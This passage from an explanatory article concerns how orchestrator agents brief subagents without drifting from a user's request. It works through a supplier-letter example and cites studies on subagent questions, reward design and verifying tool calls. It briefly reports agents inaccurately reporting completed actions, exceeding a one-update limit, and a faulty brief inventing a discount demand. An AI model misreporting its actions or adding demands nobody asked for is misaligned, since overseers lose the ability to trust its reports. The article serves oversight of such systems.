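> The user's exact request was: "Compare our three largest suppliers' delivery records for 2025 and 2026 and draft a letter to the worst performer. Use only the contract database. Send nothing. I need this for the January renewal decision." Do the whole job. For each supplier, report the number of deliveries, late deliveries, total days of delay and any other delivery problems, separately for 2025 and 2026. Draft the letter and return it with the comparison. Tell me if the worst performer's contract is not up for renewal in January. Use only the contract database, and if a record is missing, report the gap. Do not send the letter or anything else to anyone outside this session, by any channel. Only the user can lift this restriction. We know from earlier in the conversation that one supplier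 changed its name in 2025, so look under both names. I am assuming, without the user's confirmation, that the worst performer is the supplier with the most total days of delay, and that the letter should describe the delivery record and make no demands. If the late-delivery rate or another serious problem points to a different supplier, stop before drafting and report the conflict.

This is much longer than the faulty brief's 21 words but still short next to the records the subagent has to read. The orchestrator can now check it against the request before dispatching it:

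| Element of the request | What the instructions do with it |
|---|---|
| Compare delivery records | Keep it, with lateness and other problems both included |
| Three largest suppliers | Keep it |
| 2025 and 2026 | Keep it, with separate figures for each year |
| Draft a letter to the worst performer | Keep it, and label the meaning of "worst" as an assumption |
| Contract database only | Keep it, with a fallback if a record is missing |
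| Send nothing | Keep it, for every channel, and name who can lift it |
| Purpose: the January renewal decision | Keep it, and ask for a warning if the contract isn't due |

A reader can find omissions by looking for each part of the request in the brief. Comparing what the two versions forbid also shows where a restriction has been weakened. The brief says who can lift the restriction and what the subagent should return in the meantime, much like the repaired handoffs in the blocker experiment.

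A reader can find additions by tracing each detail in the brief back to the request. Every detail should come from the request or another named source, or be labelled as an assumption. The supplier's new name comes from the conversation, and "total days of delay" is a labelled assumption. The discount in the faulty brief has no source. Labelling it would have made it easy to notice, but the orchestrator should leave out a demand that the manager never hinted at, even with a label.

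The corrected brief passes this check but still contains at least one ambiguity. "Three largest suppliers" could mean the three that the firm pays most or the three that make the most deliveries, and these may be different companies. The brief copies the phrase exactly, so comparing the two texts doesn't reveal the problem. A reviewer has to consider what "largest" means to find it, and a second model may not do that. The check also can't catch a false statement that appears in both texts, or a mistake in the supplier's new name if the manager misremembered it.

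### Questions from the subagent

Something may turn out to be missing from the brief when the subagent starts work. If the subagent can message the orchestrator, as some Claude Code subagents can, it treats the reply as a normal direction for the task, but never as the user's approval of a pending action. So the orchestrator could tell the subagent which years to compare, but it couldn't release an email that the manager's settings hold for her approval.

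In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) present PORCHESTRA, a system in which a subagent can pause at any point to tell the orchestrator its progress, what is blocking it, what change it wants, and the evidence for that change. It can ask for a clearer task, more context, other tools or a larger budget. The orchestrator then revises the assignment or ends it. If the subagent continues, it keeps its work so far.

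Feng and colleagues argue against waiting until a subagent finishes before stepping in. Suppose a subagent runs for at least H steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any of them, and the orchestrator can step in only at the end. The chance that the orchestrator steps in within δ steps of the problem is then at most δ/H. With H = 40 and δ = 5, that is 12.5 per cent, because the orchestrator can help in time only if the problem arises in the last five steps. A missing year is worse than this calculation assumes, since it affects the work from the first step.

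PORCHESTRA completed an average of 9.1 per cent more tasks than the strongest alternative across tests of web research, digital assistance and software engineering. This is encouraging, but the figure combines the effects of requests for tools and budget with those of questions about the task, so it doesn't measure the value of clarification alone.

Questions help most when an omission blocks the subagent's work. PORCHESTRA's prompt suggests contacting the orchestrator about obstacles the subagent can't resolve itself, so it would rarely lead to questions about missing constraints, which agents also seldom asked about in AM-Bench. An invented discount or a clear but badly chosen measure isn't an obstacle either. A brief could ask the subagent to list its assumptions before starting, which might expose more of these problems, especially if the manager's request is attached. If the subagent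 asks what "largest" means and the manager hasn't said, the orchestrator should reply that nobody knows yet instead of making another guess.

### Checking the result against the request

When the report comes back, the orchestrator should compare it with the manager's request before rereading the brief. If it starts from the faulty brief, a table of late-delivery rates and a letter requesting a discount will look like a success. Checking them against the request first lets it catch that a year is missing, that the letter makes a demand, and that the ranking uses only one measure.

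Some drift can't be seen in the result. A figure from an old email looks the same as one from the contract database unless the subagent reports its sources or the orchestrator reads the transcript. This check also comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as sending the letter, so the software has to make that comparison before the tool call, as re-anchoring did in MasDrift.

A correct statement in a report doesn't establish what the agent did. In HSC-Bench's tool tasks, structured state raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3 to 87.3 per cent, but about 95 per cent of runs kept to the limit of one address update with or without it. In one case, Qwen 3.5 Plus had a record that an address update was complete, but repeated it and never submitted its report. To confirm that a letter wasn't sent, the orchestrator should check the record of tool calls as well as the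 subagent's statement "I have not sent it."

### Whether training rewards faithful briefs

Developers could also train orchestrators to write better briefs in the first place. The best-documented commercial example is Kimi K2.5, a model from the company Moonshot. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning while keeping the subagents unchanged. The reward is:

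r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The term r_parallel rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator in training can otherwise end up doing everything itself. The term r_finish rewards completed subtasks, to discourage the orchestrator from starting subagents with nothing useful to do. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, which leaves only r_perf, the quality of the final result.

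None of the three terms compares a brief with the user's request. The final-success term rewards a faithful brief only when drifting from the request would have lowered the score. An orchestrator that drops "Send nothing" gets the same reward as one that keeps it if the subagent happens not to send anything. While r_finish still counts, it could favour a narrow brief, since "compare late-delivery rates" is easier to finish than "find the worst performer". This is an inference from the formula, and Kimi Team do not report it.

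Training improved the results that the reward measures. On broad web searches, the swarm scored 79.0 per cent for the accuracy of individual items (F1), compared with 72.8 per cent for a single agent, and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. In *SwarmBench*, however, Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of ten orchestrators on average accuracy, although it ran the most subagents at once. That benchmark used different software and subagents, so it may not reflect how the model performs in Moonshot's own system.

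*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that the public material is not enough to reproduce Kimi K2.5's full training. Moonshot may therefore check briefs in ways it hasn't described.

Other methods come somewhat closer to judging the brief. Ruan and colleagues train an orchestrator to imitate expert delegations, including the instruction and the context, so it can learn to write faithful briefs if the experts' briefs were faithful. Feng and colleagues describe two earlier methods. One rewards the correct format at each step, and the other uses a language model to score possible delegation decisions against a rubric. A rubric could include fidelity to the user's request, but Feng and colleagues don't say whether this one does.

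PORCHESTRA's training method uses the subagents' questions. When a subagent asks for a change, a model decides whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. An unclear task may count as the orchestrator's fault, but a user changing her mind halfway through does not. The model then writes advice for improving the earlier decision, and training teaches the orchestrator to decide as it would have with that advice. This raised the success of small orchestrators by an average of 10.0 per cent relative to other training methods.

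This method rewards a clear brief more directly than the others do, but the orchestrator learns only from problems that a subagent reports. GPT-5's request for the release year of a Lord Huron song was clear, so a subagent would have had no reason to question it, and the training would have treated the brief as a good one.
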